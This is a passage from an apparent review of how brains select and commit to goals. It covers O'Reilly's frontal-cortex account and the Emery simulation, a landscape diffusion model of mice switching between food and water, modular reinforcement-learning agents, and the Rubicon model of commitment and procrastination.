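The second lever is needed because a rat that has just eaten, or has been ill, might press less for any food. Only a difference between the levers shows that the rat is using what it knows about each outcome. A goal-directed rat that pressed each lever 20 times a minute in training might now press 8 times a minute for the pellets it no longer wants and 20 times a minute for the sugar water. A rat acting from habit would press both about equally. Rats usually show the first pattern after moderate training, while long practice with one lever and one food can produce the second.

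Another test checks whether the animal knows that its action produces the outcome, which is the second mark of goal-directed behaviour. The experimenter delivers food just as often when the rat does not press the lever as when it does, and a goal-directed rat gradually stops pressing.

According to O'Reilly and colleagues, the standard finding is that an animal needs an intact OFC and the connected part of the basal ganglia to stop working for a food that has become unpleasant. But the finding depends on the task. In some experiments, rats with OFC damage failed to adjust their responses to a cue for a devalued food but adjusted their lever pressing normally.

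An animal that keeps working for the spoiled food may be acting from habit, with the sight of the lever triggering the press, but failing the test doesn't prove this. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that simpler brain systems might still supply a crude goal, such as finding food when hungry, that doesn't take into account that this particular food has spoiled. They leave open how much goal-driven behaviour can survive without the OFC.

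Passing the devaluation test does not prove deliberation either. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026), a review of how the frontal cortex and basal ganglia work together, describes two kinds of automatic behaviour that remain sensitive to devaluation. A familiar setting can activate a goal without thought, and some habits run only while a particular goal is active. For example, a commuter may take the usual turning without thinking, but only when driving to work.

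To apply the test to the footballer, the experimenter could tell her at half-time that she has already had all the exercise she needs. If she stopped trying to score, scoring was a means to exercise. If she carried on, the experimenter would have to devalue something else, perhaps her teammates' company, by sending them home and leaving her to play with strangers.

### Outcome, plan and net worth

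O'Reilly divides a goal into an outcome (OFC), a plan (dlPFC) and the net worth of the two together (ACC). This division fits the test, because a change in the value of food should affect the outcome part first.

Selection starts with the body and the emotions. The hypothalamus and the amygdala, a structure that helps attach emotional importance to events, are among the areas whose signals converge on the OFC. There they activate representations of outcomes that would meet the current need, such as water or company. These representations have to be specific, because a plan for getting water is useless for getting food. In *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues used brain imaging to show that OFC responses in people distinguished which food a picture predicted, even after they had controlled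 for the foods' value.

The dlPFC then represents a plan that suits the outcome. It works with the parietal cortex, which represents what carrying out the plan should look like, such as the ball going into the net. The ACC combines the value of the outcome with the effort, risk and uncertainty of the plan. This estimate affects the other two areas, so a plan whose effort, risk or uncertainty seems too high loses strength and another can replace it. O'Reilly suggests that the ACC's estimate also determines how vigorously the person acts.

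Each area forms a loop with its own part of the basal ganglia. Signals go from the cortex to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, and return to the same area through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain. These loops control when an area's activity changes and when it stays steady. A fourth loop, through a motor area, selects movements. The section on flexibility explains how Go and NoGo neurons open and close the loops.

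There is some evidence for separate loops. O'Reilly and colleagues predicted that the lower part of the striatum, which serves the OFC and ACC, would be most active at the start and end of a task, when the animal takes on a goal and when that goal ends. They expected the upper part to be active in between, as the animal selects one action after another. Recordings from a T-shaped maze match these predictions. Neurons in the lower striatum fired at the start and then increasingly near the end, while those in the upper striatum fired at various points in between, particularly at the fork. The rise near the end is ambiguous, however, because the animal was also getting closer to its reward.

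Damage to the ACC makes animals less willing to choose a large reward that takes a lot of effort over a smaller, easier one. Cutting its connection with the amygdala has a similar effect, but so does depleting dopamine. These experiments therefore show that the ACC contributes to such choices, but not that the brain works out an option's net worth there.

### Settling by constraint satisfaction

In O'Reilly's account, the three areas make the decision together, rather than one area making it and passing it on. They all influence one another at once until their activity settles into a combination that fits together, a process called constraint satisfaction.

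A small network shows how this works. It has two outcome units, "score" and "rest", and two plan units, "run forward" and "stay back". Each unit is either active (a = 1) or inactive (a = 0). The network's goodness G measures how well the active units fit together:

G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ bᵢaᵢ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between units i and j, where each pair is counted once, and bᵢ is the input unit i receives from outside the network. Suppose the footballer's eagerness gives "score" an input of 2, and her tired legs give "rest" an input of 1. "Score" and "run forward" support each other with a link of 3, and "rest" and "stay back" with a link of 2. The two outcomes compete through a link of −4, and so do the two plans. All other links are 0.

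| Active units | Goodness |
|---|---|
| Score, run forward | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Rest, stay back | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Score, stay back | 2 |
| Rest, run forward | 1 |

The network starts with every unit inactive and changes one unit at a time, whenever the change increases G. If "score" becomes active first, "run forward" follows and G reaches 5. If "rest" becomes active first, "stay back" follows and G reaches 3. The network then stays at this lower value because no single change can increase G. Activating "score", for example, would add 2 and subtract 4. O'Reilly acknowledges this limit when he writes that the process maximises the fit at least locally.

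The units in his models have graded levels of activity and adjust together over many small steps. He thinks this could help explain how influences outside people's awareness affect their decisions, since a weak input can change the outcome without being represented as a reason.

### Emery, the simulated rat

O'Reilly and colleagues put these ideas into a simulated rat called Emery, after the software that runs it, *emergent*. Emery lives in a maze shaped like a plus sign and sees it through a simulated camera. Each of four coloured landmarks marks a place with a different reward, and three of the rewards can taste bad:

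| Landmark | Reward | What it supplies | Chance of a bad taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Water | Water | None |
| Red | Meat | Protein | 50% (sulphurous or rotten) |
| Yellow | Sugar | Calories | 70% (sour) |
| Green | Vegetables | Vitamins | 80% (bitter) |

Emery first explores at random and learns what each landmark leads to. After that, every run begins with two deprivations. If Emery is short of water and vitamins, it selects a target as follows:

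1. The two shortages activate the OFC units for water and vegetables.
2. These activate the ACC units that stand for approaching the blue and green landmarks.
3. The green unit activates another OFC unit, for bitterness, because Emery has learned that vegetables are often bitter.
4. The bitterness unit inhibits the green unit. The blue and green units compete, so a small advantage for blue grows until blue wins.
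5. The network holds the winning pattern. Emery turns until it sees the blue landmark, then walks towards it and drinks.

The next run starts with a new random pair of shortages. Emery needs only one movement plan, "approach the target", and can apply it to any landmark.

The simulation shows that the parts can work together. A network with no central decision-maker starts from camera images and bodily shortages, selects one target and reaches it. Because of the settling process, whether the network chooses an option also depends on the other options available, as is often the case with people. Emery would also respond at once to one kind of devaluation. If it were no longer thirsty, the OFC unit for water would lose its input and the blue plan would lose its support.

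However, the choice is easy enough that subtracting each option's expected unpleasantness from its benefit would also favour water, so the result does not show that a brain needs constraint satisfaction. O'Reilly and colleagues present Emery as a demonstration of their principles and leave comparisons with particular experiments for later.

Emery also starts with much of what a real rat would have to acquire. Its object recognition and approach plan were trained beforehand. Bad tastes stand in for every kind of drawback, including effort and danger. The program, rather than a learned process in the simulated basal ganglia, switches on the activity that holds the goal. Every reward fully satisfies the need it serves, and the four possible outcomes are fixed in advance.

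The single movement plan matters most for O'Reilly's theory because Emery's dlPFC never has to choose between plans for the same outcome, such as a short climb and a long walk to the same water. The simulation therefore tests how outcomes compete, but hardly tests how an outcome and a plan adjust to each other.

### The Rubicon version

*Rubicon*, part of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes a newer, more detailed version of the theory for a simulator called Axon. This version divides the work among five brain areas, including the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex, which are neighbouring parts of the rodent's medial frontal cortex.

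| Part of the goal | O'Reilly's 2020 account | Rubicon |
|---|---|---|
| Specific outcome | OFC | OFC |
| General value of the outcome | No separate area | Infralimbic cortex |
| Plan | dlPFC | dlPFC |
| Effort and uncertainty | ACC | ACC |
| Net worth | ACC | Prelimbic cortex |

The ACC now has only half of its former role. It estimates the cost of a plan, and the prelimbic cortex weighs that cost against the value of the outcome.

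In Rubicon, the areas also lock in their activity together. The basal ganglia evaluate the combined state, and if it is good enough, a part of the thalamus that projects to all these frontal areas sends a common signal to maintain it. If each area had an entirely independent gate, the OFC could keep representing water while the dlPFC maintained a plan for reaching vegetables.

Diehl and Redish (2023), in *Differential processing of decision information in subregions of rodent medial prefrontal cortex*, recorded from the whole depth of the medial frontal cortex in eight rats making economic decisions, and found four functional domains. The recordings give some support for dividing this region into specialised subregions, but they don't establish that the three areas Rubicon uses there have the roles it gives them.

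### What the neurons respond to

Recordings show that neurons for outcomes, plans and net worth are not confined to the OFC, dlPFC and ACC respectively. Wallis and Kennerley (2010), in *Heterogeneous reward signals in prefrontal cortex*, reviewed evidence that neurons throughout the frontal cortex respond to upcoming rewards. O'Reilly accepts that individual neurons in all three areas respond to all three factors, but he claims that the areas differ more clearly when researchers analyse the pattern across many neurons.

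Averaging the firing rates of those neurons would hide the pattern. Suppose one neuron's firing rises from 5 to 15 spikes a second as an option gets better, while another's falls from 15 to 5. Their average is 10 for both the good option and the bad one, although either neuron's rate alone distinguishes the two. Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found this kind of cancellation in the prefrontal cortex (*Double dissociation of value computations in orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate neurons*).

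They also found that some ACC neurons used the same code for value whichever feature of the decision it came from, as a calculation of net worth would require. OFC neurons lacked this common code and represented the value of the chosen option relative to recent choices. The ACC result fits O'Reilly's account well, but the OFC result suggests that OFC does more than identify the outcome.

*Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (Rich and Wallis, 2016) used the pattern of activity across many OFC neurons to follow single decisions as they unfolded. The pattern switched back and forth between the values of the two options, and the switching predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or waver. The OFC therefore takes part in comparing options, but it may not combine all of an option's attributes into one value. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons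 between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025), monkeys saw the attributes of each option as separate cues. OFC neurons represented the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. This is consistent with another area combining the attributes' values.

*Capturing the temporal evolution of choice across prefrontal cortex* (Hunt, Behrens and colleagues, 2015) provides some of the evidence for the dlPFC. Four monkeys chose between pictures that stood for different amounts of juice, each requiring either effort or a delay. Neurons in the OFC, ACC and dlPFC all represented the value of the chosen picture, with similar timing. Only the dlPFC went from comparing the two possible eye movements, about 300 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, to representing the chosen movement at about 700 milliseconds. This is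 roughly what we would expect if the dlPFC handles plans, because planning involves turning values into an action.

Hunt and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about saying that neurons represent value. If activity builds up faster when an option is better, it will be higher at any moment during the build-up, and will therefore correlate with value even if the neurons don't represent value itself. When they accounted for the speed and strength of this build-up, the signal for chosen value shrank, but the signals for comparing and choosing movements did not.

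Another result only partly fits the theory. The state of the ACC explained more of the dlPFC's firing on effort trials than on delay trials, while the state of the OFC explained more on delay trials. O'Reilly and colleagues expected the ACC to handle effort, delay and risk alike. The pattern is closer to an alternative that *Valuation and decision-making in frontal cortex* (Rushworth, Kolling and colleagues, 2012) describes, in which frontal circuits work in parallel on different types of decision instead of each contributing one part of every decision.

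Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, tested what prefrontal areas represent when an animal has to know where its choices lead. Two monkeys first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual second screen on 70% of trials and to the other picture's usual screen on 30%. A second choice then earned a high, medium or low reward. Suppose picture A leads by chance to B's usual screen, and the monkey gets a high reward there. A model-free agent tends to choose A again, while a model-based agent, which uses its knowledge of where each picture usually leads, chooses B. The monkeys used both strategies but relied more on the model-based one.

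The researchers recorded from the ACC, the dlPFC and two parts of the striatum. All four areas represented the reward and whether the transition was usual or rare, but the ACC represented them most strongly. The ACC, and to a lesser extent one part of the striatum, also represented the combination of first choice, transition and reward from which a monkey could work out what to do next. This fits poorly with a theory that assigns plans to the dlPFC, since knowing which choice leads where is part of planning. The experiment provides less evidence about net worth, because the two first choices did not differ in effort, and none about the OFC, where the researchers did not record.

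Koszeghy and Passecker propose a different map altogether. They divide behaviour into levels that run at the same time:

| Level | Frontal area | Part of the striatum | For the footballer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | vmPFC | Lower | The ball in the net |
| Strategy | Upper medial prefrontal cortex and lateral OFC | Upper inner | Wait at the far post for a cross |
| Action | Motor cortex and upper ACC | Upper outer | Jump and head the ball |

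In O'Reilly's account, the OFC, dlPFC and ACC hold three aspects of one goal. In the account described here, the areas hold commitments of different lengths, from long-term goals down to single movements, and the striatum maintains each one until something ends it.

Some of Koszeghy and Passecker's evidence for the top level comes from patients who had electrodes in the lower striatum to treat depression. Within a minute of doctors switching on the current, one patient remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. Another said she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime twelve years earlier. Both wishes were specific, but these are two anecdotes, and the stimulation may have raised the patients' general motivation while other parts of the brain supplied the particular goals.

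The two maps conflict less than their labels suggest. Much of Koszeghy and Passecker's evidence comes from rodents, and brain areas with the same name do not always correspond across species. They add that the borders in brain atlases often simplify gradual changes in function and wiring. Recordings from across the mouse brain also suggest that signals about the current goal may be much more widespread than either map shows.

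Recordings alone are unlikely to settle the question, because a neuron can carry information that the animal does not use. A stronger test would vary the outcome, the plan and the effort separately in the same animals while briefly silencing one area at a time. If O'Reilly is right, an animal with a silenced OFC should keep working for a devalued food but still avoid unnecessary effort. If frontal circuits instead specialise in types of decision, the effect of silencing an area should depend mainly on the type of decision the animal faces.

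## Choosing between competing needs

Emery, the simulated rat, chose water over vegetables because it had learned that vegetables often taste bad. The choice is harder to model when neither option has a drawback. Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay stuck between them. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the puzzle became known as Buridan's ass.

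The drive equation doesn't solve it, because equal deficits make eating and drinking equally rewarding. Tossing a coin would get the donkey its first mouthful. But one mouthful barely reduces a need, so an animal faces much the same choice hundreds of times in a row, and a model has to predict the whole sequence. Suppose an animal needs six sips of water (W) and four bites of food (F), and can take only one at a time. Three simple rules predict different sequences:

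| Rule | A typical sequence | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfy one need fully, then the other | WWWWWWFFFF | One switch |
| Always serve the larger need | WWWFWFWFWF | A run until the needs are equal, then regular alternation |
| Choose at random | WFFWWWFWFW | Short, irregular runs |

The second rule, always serving the larger need, could also produce longer runs, because a drink takes minutes to have its full effect on thirst. The animal would keep drinking for a while after it had drunk enough, then do the same with food. Its runs would still be regular in length. If it chose by flipping a fair coin, its runs would average two choices, and only one in 512 would reach ten.

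### What hungry and thirsty mice do

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave mice a choice between food and water. They restricted the animals' food and water, held their heads still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from their mouths. One spout delivered water and the other a salted liquid food. An odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got, about 5 microlitres at a time. On a third of trials, a different odour signalled that neither was available. The mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they wanted neither food nor water.

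In 22 sessions with 15 mice, none of the three rules fitted. The mice chose the same reward many times in a row, then suddenly switched. The lengths of these bouts varied as expected if the mouse had the same chance of switching at every choice, however long the bout had lasted. The best estimate of that chance was about 6%, which makes the average bout about 16 choices long.

To compare the two needs, Richman and colleagues defined thirst as the amount of water the mouse would still drink before the session ended, and hunger as the amount of food it would still eat. Mice were more likely to choose water when they were thirstier than they were hungry. But when the needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and generally did so more than 80% of the time even as the other need became larger. The last choice predicted the next one significantly better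 than the two needs did.

This measure of need has a weakness, because it relies on what the mouse drinks later to estimate its thirst at an earlier moment. A blood test would be more independent, but a better measure would probably still show long, irregular bouts rather than regular alternation.

Two simpler explanations for the bouts fit the evidence poorly. One is that salted food made the mice thirsty and so triggered the next bout of drinking, but the amount of food eaten in one bout did not predict the amount of water drunk in the next. The other is that mice whose heads were held still found it easier to keep licking in the same direction. But mice still collected food and water in long bouts when they could move freely and had to run diagonally across a chamber for every reward, from a lever to a reward port and back, passing through the middle each time.

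### Brain activity before the choice

In seven of the mice, Richman and colleagues recorded from many brain regions at once, including the frontal cortex, basal ganglia, hypothalamus and midbrain. They analysed activity in the last second before each odour, when the mouse could not know whether a reward was about to become available. In about 20% of the neurons, the firing rate in that second carried information about whether the mouse would next choose food or water. Neurons in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than those in the cortex.

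The activity predicted the next choice about as well after unrewarded trials as after rewarded ones, so it was not just an after-effect of the last reward. Small movements of the mouse also predicted the choice, but less accurately. According to Richman and colleagues, the finding solves the puzzle of Buridan's ass, because the donkey's brain already favours one option before the donkey reaches the food and water.

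The researchers then made mice artificially thirsty by using light to activate neurons that normally respond when the blood becomes too concentrated. In mice that were hungry but not thirsty, ten seconds of light sometimes made them switch from food to water and sometimes had no effect. After a switch, the mouse often kept choosing water when the light was off, and the effect lasted at least ten seconds. These behavioural tests used only two hungry mice and two sated ones, though each pair received more than 60 periods of stimulation.

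### The landscape model

To explain these results, Richman and colleagues borrowed an equation from physics that describes a particle drifting through a liquid. The state of the brain is a point x on a landscape with three wells, one for water, one for food and one for everything else the mouse might do. When the odour arrives, the mouse drinks if the point is in the water zone, eats if it is in the food zone, and otherwise ignores both. Between choices the point moves according to:

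dx = −a∇E(x, needs)dt + b dW

Here E is the height of the landscape and ∇E its slope. The first term moves the point downhill, with strength a. The second term adds a random push dW at each instant, with strength b. The landscape itself depends on thirst T and hunger H:

E(x) = −log(sTφ_w(x) + sHφ_f(x) + φ_o(x))

Each φ is a bell-shaped curve centred on one of the wells, and s sets the importance of hunger and thirst relative to everything else. As thirst grows, the water well gets deeper. As the mouse drinks, the well becomes shallower again, with a delay of a few minutes.

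Because of the downhill pull, a point in the water well usually rolls back after a random push, so the mouse keeps choosing water. Occasionally, several pushes in the same direction carry the point over the ridge, and it then rolls quickly into the food well. The point's position soon stops depending on how long it has been in a well, so a switch is about as likely late in a bout as early in it, as long as the needs stay the same.

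A longer wait gives the point more time to cross. If the needs are balanced and the chance of crossing is ω per second in either direction, the probability that the point is on the other side after t seconds is:

P(switch) = ½(1 − e^(−2ωt))

With ω = 0.009, close to the value the fitted model implies, the mouse switches 4% of the time after a 5-second wait, 8% after 10 seconds and 21% after 30 seconds. As the wait grows, the probability levels off at 50%, where the last choice no longer predicts the next. Trials came roughly ten seconds apart, so the 8% rate agrees with the finding that mice repeated more than 90% of their choices.

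Now suppose the mouse is thirstier than it is hungry, so the point crosses to the water side at 0.012 per second and to the food side at 0.006. Over a long period, the point would spend two-thirds of its time on the water side. But ten seconds after choosing food, the mouse would choose food again 89% of the time. The needs therefore strongly affect how the mouse divides a session between food and water, but only slightly affect any single choice.

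According to the equation, doubling both hunger and thirst lowers the whole region around the food and water wells by about the same amount, so the height of the ridge above the wells barely changes. A severely deprived donkey should therefore switch between food and water about as often as a mildly deprived one, although it would be less likely to do something else. An experimenter could test this by varying how long the mice went without food and water.

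### What the model was fitted to and what it predicted

Richman and colleagues fitted three parameters (a, b and s) to the choices in the 22 sessions and set the rest by hand, including the shapes of the wells and the delay before a drink reduces thirst. The model reproduced the distribution of bout lengths and the effect of relative need. This shows that three fitted parameters are enough to describe the behaviour, but it is not a prediction, because the parameters were fitted to the same choices. Switching was more common after longer waits, with a moderate fit (R² = 0.41), but the fitting had also used the time between choices.

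The neural results are a better test because the researchers refitted a and b only to the behaviour of the seven recorded mice, not to the recordings. In the model, the point is often close to the ridge just before a switch, so its position at that time should predict the next choice poorly. In the recordings, activity that normally predicted the choice also became unreliable just before a switch, and the closer it was to the midpoint between "food" and "water", the more likely the mouse was to switch.

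The model also predicted the effect of artificial thirst when the mouse had no choice to make. With the spouts out of reach, stimulation on average moved brain activity towards the pattern that preceded water choices, and the activity returned slowly after the light went off. Some periods of stimulation had no visible effect. But the researchers had to make the downhill pull 3.3 times stronger to match the size and timing of the effects. They chose that value by comparing simulations with the behavioural results, and they report that the unadjusted model gave qualitatively similar results.

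The noise is the part of the model that most needs independent evidence. The random pushes come from physics, where they represent collisions with water molecules that nobody tracks. In the brain, they represent fast activity unrelated to hunger or thirst, such as responses to odours, in networks that also carry the slower signal. A push that looks random to the researchers may therefore have a definite cause, such as a sound in the corridor.

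Richman and colleagues compared their model with a rival in which the point crosses into the other well only when an outside signal occasionally forces it. Their own model fitted the recordings better. But they made every outside signal strong enough to force a crossing, and they acknowledge that the two models would be harder to tell apart if the signals varied in strength and came more often. They also recorded from only a small part of the brain, so they could have missed a region that triggers the switches.

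Other researchers have reached a similar design by starting with the agent's needs. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (Guerrero Rosado, Amil and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent whose drives compete until its activity settles into one of several stable patterns. The agent moved around an open space much as a rodent does.

### How brain activity can outlast its cause

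The landscape model assumes that neurons can hold a state for minutes without continuous input. In mice, some groups of neurons in the hypothalamus come close to this. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* reports activity that rises as a fight escalates and stays high between attacks. A line attractor is like a long valley with a nearly flat floor. Activity that moves up the sides quickly returns to the floor, but activity that moves along the floor stays near its new position.

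In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested whether these neurons sustain the activity themselves or pass on a signal from elsewhere. Mice with their heads held still watched other mice fight, which produces similar activity. The researchers identified neurons that contributed to the slow signal, removed the fighting mice, and then used light to activate five of those neurons in two-second pulses with 20-second gaps. Activity rose with each pulse, up to the third, and decayed slowly without returning to its starting level. When they activated five neurons linked to a faster signal, activity returned to its starting level after every pulse.

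Neurons in the slow group excited one another, and the stronger these connections were in a mouse, the more slowly the activity faded (r² = 0.87 in eight mice). In simulations using the measured density of connections, ordinary fast connections could not sustain the activity long enough, but slow chemical signals with effects lasting about 20 seconds could. Liu, Nair and colleagues found a line attractor in the same region in female mice during mating (*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, 2024).

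These results make the persistence in the landscape model more plausible, but they concern a different kind of state. A position along a valley can represent how aggressive a mouse is, whereas separate wells represent which of two things it will pursue. The stimulation also caused no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, though they could not fight with their heads held still. The experiments did not test a conflict between two needs, so the mechanism behind the food and water bouts may be different.

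### How one need can suppress another

In the landscape model, hunger affects drinking only by changing the shape of the landscape. The brain also has more direct ways to put one need ahead of another. *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* describes a group of neurons in fruit flies. Activating these neurons made flies with plenty of water seek more of it and strongly reduced feeding.

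In mice, hunger and thirst change how strongly dopamine neurons respond to cues for food and water. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, taught mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. Most of the dopamine neurons they recorded responded to both tones (72% in hungry mice and 62% in thirsty ones), but the average response was about three times as large for the tone signaling the resource the mice lacked as for the other tone. In mice that had eaten enough, activating the hypothalamus's AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, increased the response to the food tone but not to the water tone.

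This fits the Reward Bases idea that the brain weights each type of reward by current need. It fits less well with that model's prediction that individual dopamine neurons specialise, because neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other.

Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, report that activity in the same hunger neurons also suppresses dopamine responses to rewards other than food. If so, hunger makes food more attractive and other rewards less attractive, which would make the choice between them clearer. This might differ from the earlier result because the earlier experiment measured responses to a tone for water, while this one measured responses to the rewards themselves. Mamaligas and colleagues tested mice that were short of food or water, never both,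 so their results show how a need changes the value of a cue, but not how the brain chooses when both cues are attractive.

The neurons that track a need may not be the ones that drive its pursuit. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* found that AgRP neurons behaved more like a signal of need, and another group, in the lateral hypothalamus, more like a signal of motivation. The landscape model similarly separates the depth of a well, which follows the need, from the position of the point, which determines what the animal does.

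### One learner for each need

Modular RL instead has an agent learn about each need separately. In the agent that Dulberg and colleagues built, each of four networks learns the value of actions for one need, and the needs conflict only when the agent adds up those values to choose an action. In an agent with a single network, the designer has already resolved the conflict by combining all the needs into one reward.

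Suppose an agent needs water and food, and can go left, right or up:

| Action | Water network | Food network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to a fountain | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Right, to a canteen | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Up, to a stall with a little of both | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The agent goes up, although neither network ranks that action first. A rule that gave full control to the network for the stronger need, hunger or thirst, would not choose this compromise.

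*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* points out that an animal that has found water has to keep using it while it searches for food. A modular agent should suit this kind of world if a trip for one need also teaches the networks for its other needs about new places. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, the later version of the work on modular agents, these agents still kept their needs in balance as the number of needs increased.

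The 2022 experiments were simple. The resources never ran out, each sat in its own part of a small grid, and the agents gave very little weight to later rewards. Their discount factor was 0.5, so each step of delay halved a reward's weight, leaving about 3% after five steps. Dulberg and colleagues combined the networks only by simple addition, and suggest that another learning agent could adjust each network's influence.

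A modular agent also has no memory of which need it was serving, which matters more for the problem of Buridan's ass. In the grid, it has a reason to stay with one resource for a while because the others are several steps away, but it would have no such reason with two spouts within reach of its tongue. An agent that added up accurate values would tend to serve the larger need and then alternate, as in the second of the three simple rules. A designer could produce long, irregular bouts by giving the modular agent a persistent state that favours the need it is already serving. Modular RL, which explains how an agent can learn what each action is worth to each need, could therefore be combined with the landscape model, which explains why the agent might keep acting on one need.

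### Does switching by chance count as choosing a goal?

A mouse that switches between food and water because of a random push may still have chosen, even though it did not compare the two at that moment. When two options are about equally good, picking by chance is sensible, and further comparison would waste time. The mouse's needs also set the odds, so it gets enough of both over a whole session.

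It is less certain that the persistent state represents a goal. By Molinaro and Collins's definition, the mouse would have to represent a future outcome, such as having water in its mouth. But food came from the right-hand spout and water from the left, so activity that predicts a water choice might instead represent readiness to lick left. The artificial thirst experiment makes this less likely, since the activity changed while the spouts were out of reach, but a thirsty mouse might still prepare the movement that usually brings water. Swapping the spouts halfway through a session would help distinguish these explanations. If the state represents water, the mouse should switch to the right-hand spout, and the same pattern of activity should precede its licks there.

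Even if the model does represent water, it covers only part of goal selection. Its landscape depends on hunger and thirst, not on effort, danger or the quality of the food. A random push that sent an animal towards a predator would do far more harm than one that made it take an unnecessary sip. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (2026) notes that defence usually takes priority over feeding, but that hunger can shift this balance so that animals tolerate pain or threat to get food. A modeller could add a well for safety, but would have to explain how a sudden threat can deepen it fast enough.

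Richman and colleagues suggest that too much noise might contribute to the disorganised behaviour of schizophrenia, and too little to the restricted routines of some autistic people or the reduced exploration seen in depression. They did not test these ideas, which they offer for future work. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* proposes, based on simulated agents, that the advantages of modular learning may explain why people have long been described as having "multiple selves".

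Extending the model from two bodily needs to human plans is a large step. Evolution supplied the wells for food and water, and eating and drinking make them shallower. A modeller who adds a well for the office worker's report has to explain where it came from, what sets its depth and why it deepens as the deadline approaches. People can also compare plans deliberately before switching and stay with a goal for years, while a mouse's bout of eating or drinking lasts a few minutes.

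The model might describe some of her afternoon quite well, such as the drift from one easy email to the next before she starts on the report. It is less good at describing her break for a sandwich. When the point moves into the food well, the landscape still represents how much the report matters, but not that she has started it or which sentence she stopped at.

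## Commitment: what changes once a goal is chosen

In the landscape model, a mouse keeps eating because random pushes rarely carry it out of the food well, and choosing food does not make the well any deeper. In 1987 the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed that in people the choice itself changes how the mind works. A person weighs possible goals before choosing one, then stops weighing them and concentrates on how to reach it. Psychologists call this the Rubicon model, after the river Julius Caesar crossed, committing himself to civil war.

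Randall O'Reilly and his colleagues independently developed a similar theory. In the version given in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, an agent has two value functions, or rules for working out what a goal is worth. When selecting a goal, it judges the options conservatively and looks for the best ratio of benefit to cost. Once it is pursuing a goal, it gives extra weight to finishing that goal.

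### Why devotion calls for caution

A person pursuing a goal can become so absorbed in it that she neglects other important needs. Because any goal carries this risk of overcommitment, O'Reilly argues that people need to be careful about which goals they take on.

Suppose, for example, that the office worker gains 10 points for finishing a chapter of her report and loses 1 for each hour she works on it. The chapter is equally likely to take 4 hours or 20, and she will find out which only after 4 hours. If she can stop then, she gains 10 − 4 = 6 in the good case and loses 4 in the bad one, an average gain of 1. If she can't stop until the chapter is done, she gains 6 or loses 10, an average loss of 2. Answering an email gains her 0.5 in either case. She should therefore start the chapter only if she trusts herself to stop when it turns out to be a long one, and otherwise answer emails.

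The argument applies only to goals that might go badly. If a tax return will certainly take three hours, being unable to stop halfway doesn't make it take longer, so being locked in gives someone little reason to avoid it, except that they might miss something better in the meantime. The argument therefore does little to explain why people put off taxes and cleaning, which are among the standard examples of procrastination.

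The textbook gives two reasons for an agent to be devoted to its goal. An agent that keeps changing goals is unlikely to finish any of them, and one that makes a half-hearted attempt learns little from failing, because it can't tell whether the plan was bad or it didn't try hard enough. To limit the drawbacks of devotion, the textbook recommends committing to the shortest goals that still have a clear outcome, which typically last seconds to minutes. The office worker's active goal would then be to write the next paragraph, while the report would stay in the background and influence which goal she selects next.

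This makes the theory more practical but harder to test. An hour and a half of writing is then a long chain of short commitments, and commitment to one paragraph does not explain why the writer then starts another instead of stopping for lunch. The textbook suggests that engaging with each step also strengthens the larger plan.

### Procrastination and its opposite

O'Reilly uses the theory to explain procrastination. He argues that the brain evolved in times of scarcity, so its cautious process for selecting goals favours quick, safe rewards over long, uncertain projects. An office worker answers easy emails until the deadline makes her report urgent enough for her to choose it. Once she starts, she finds it less unpleasant than she expected. O'Reilly takes this surprise as a clear sign that people value goals differently before and after they commit to them.

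His evidence is mostly introspection, and ordinary discounting can explain much of it. Suppose finishing the report brings a reward of 10 on the tenth step, an email brings 2 on the next step, and γ = 0.8. The report is worth 10 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 1.3 at the start, so she answers the email. If a deadline forces her through the first five steps, the report is then worth 10 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1, and she prefers to continue. Her preference switches from the email to the report even though her value function stays the same. She could have been pleasantly surprised because she had overestimated the effort.

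The Rubicon model makes a more distinctive prediction, that a goal becomes more attractive at the moment of choice, before there has been any progress. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment that supports this. Adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep the same goal once they saw the costs, although they had not yet started pursuing it. This is much better evidence than an everyday anecdote, though some participants may simply have wanted to appear consistent.

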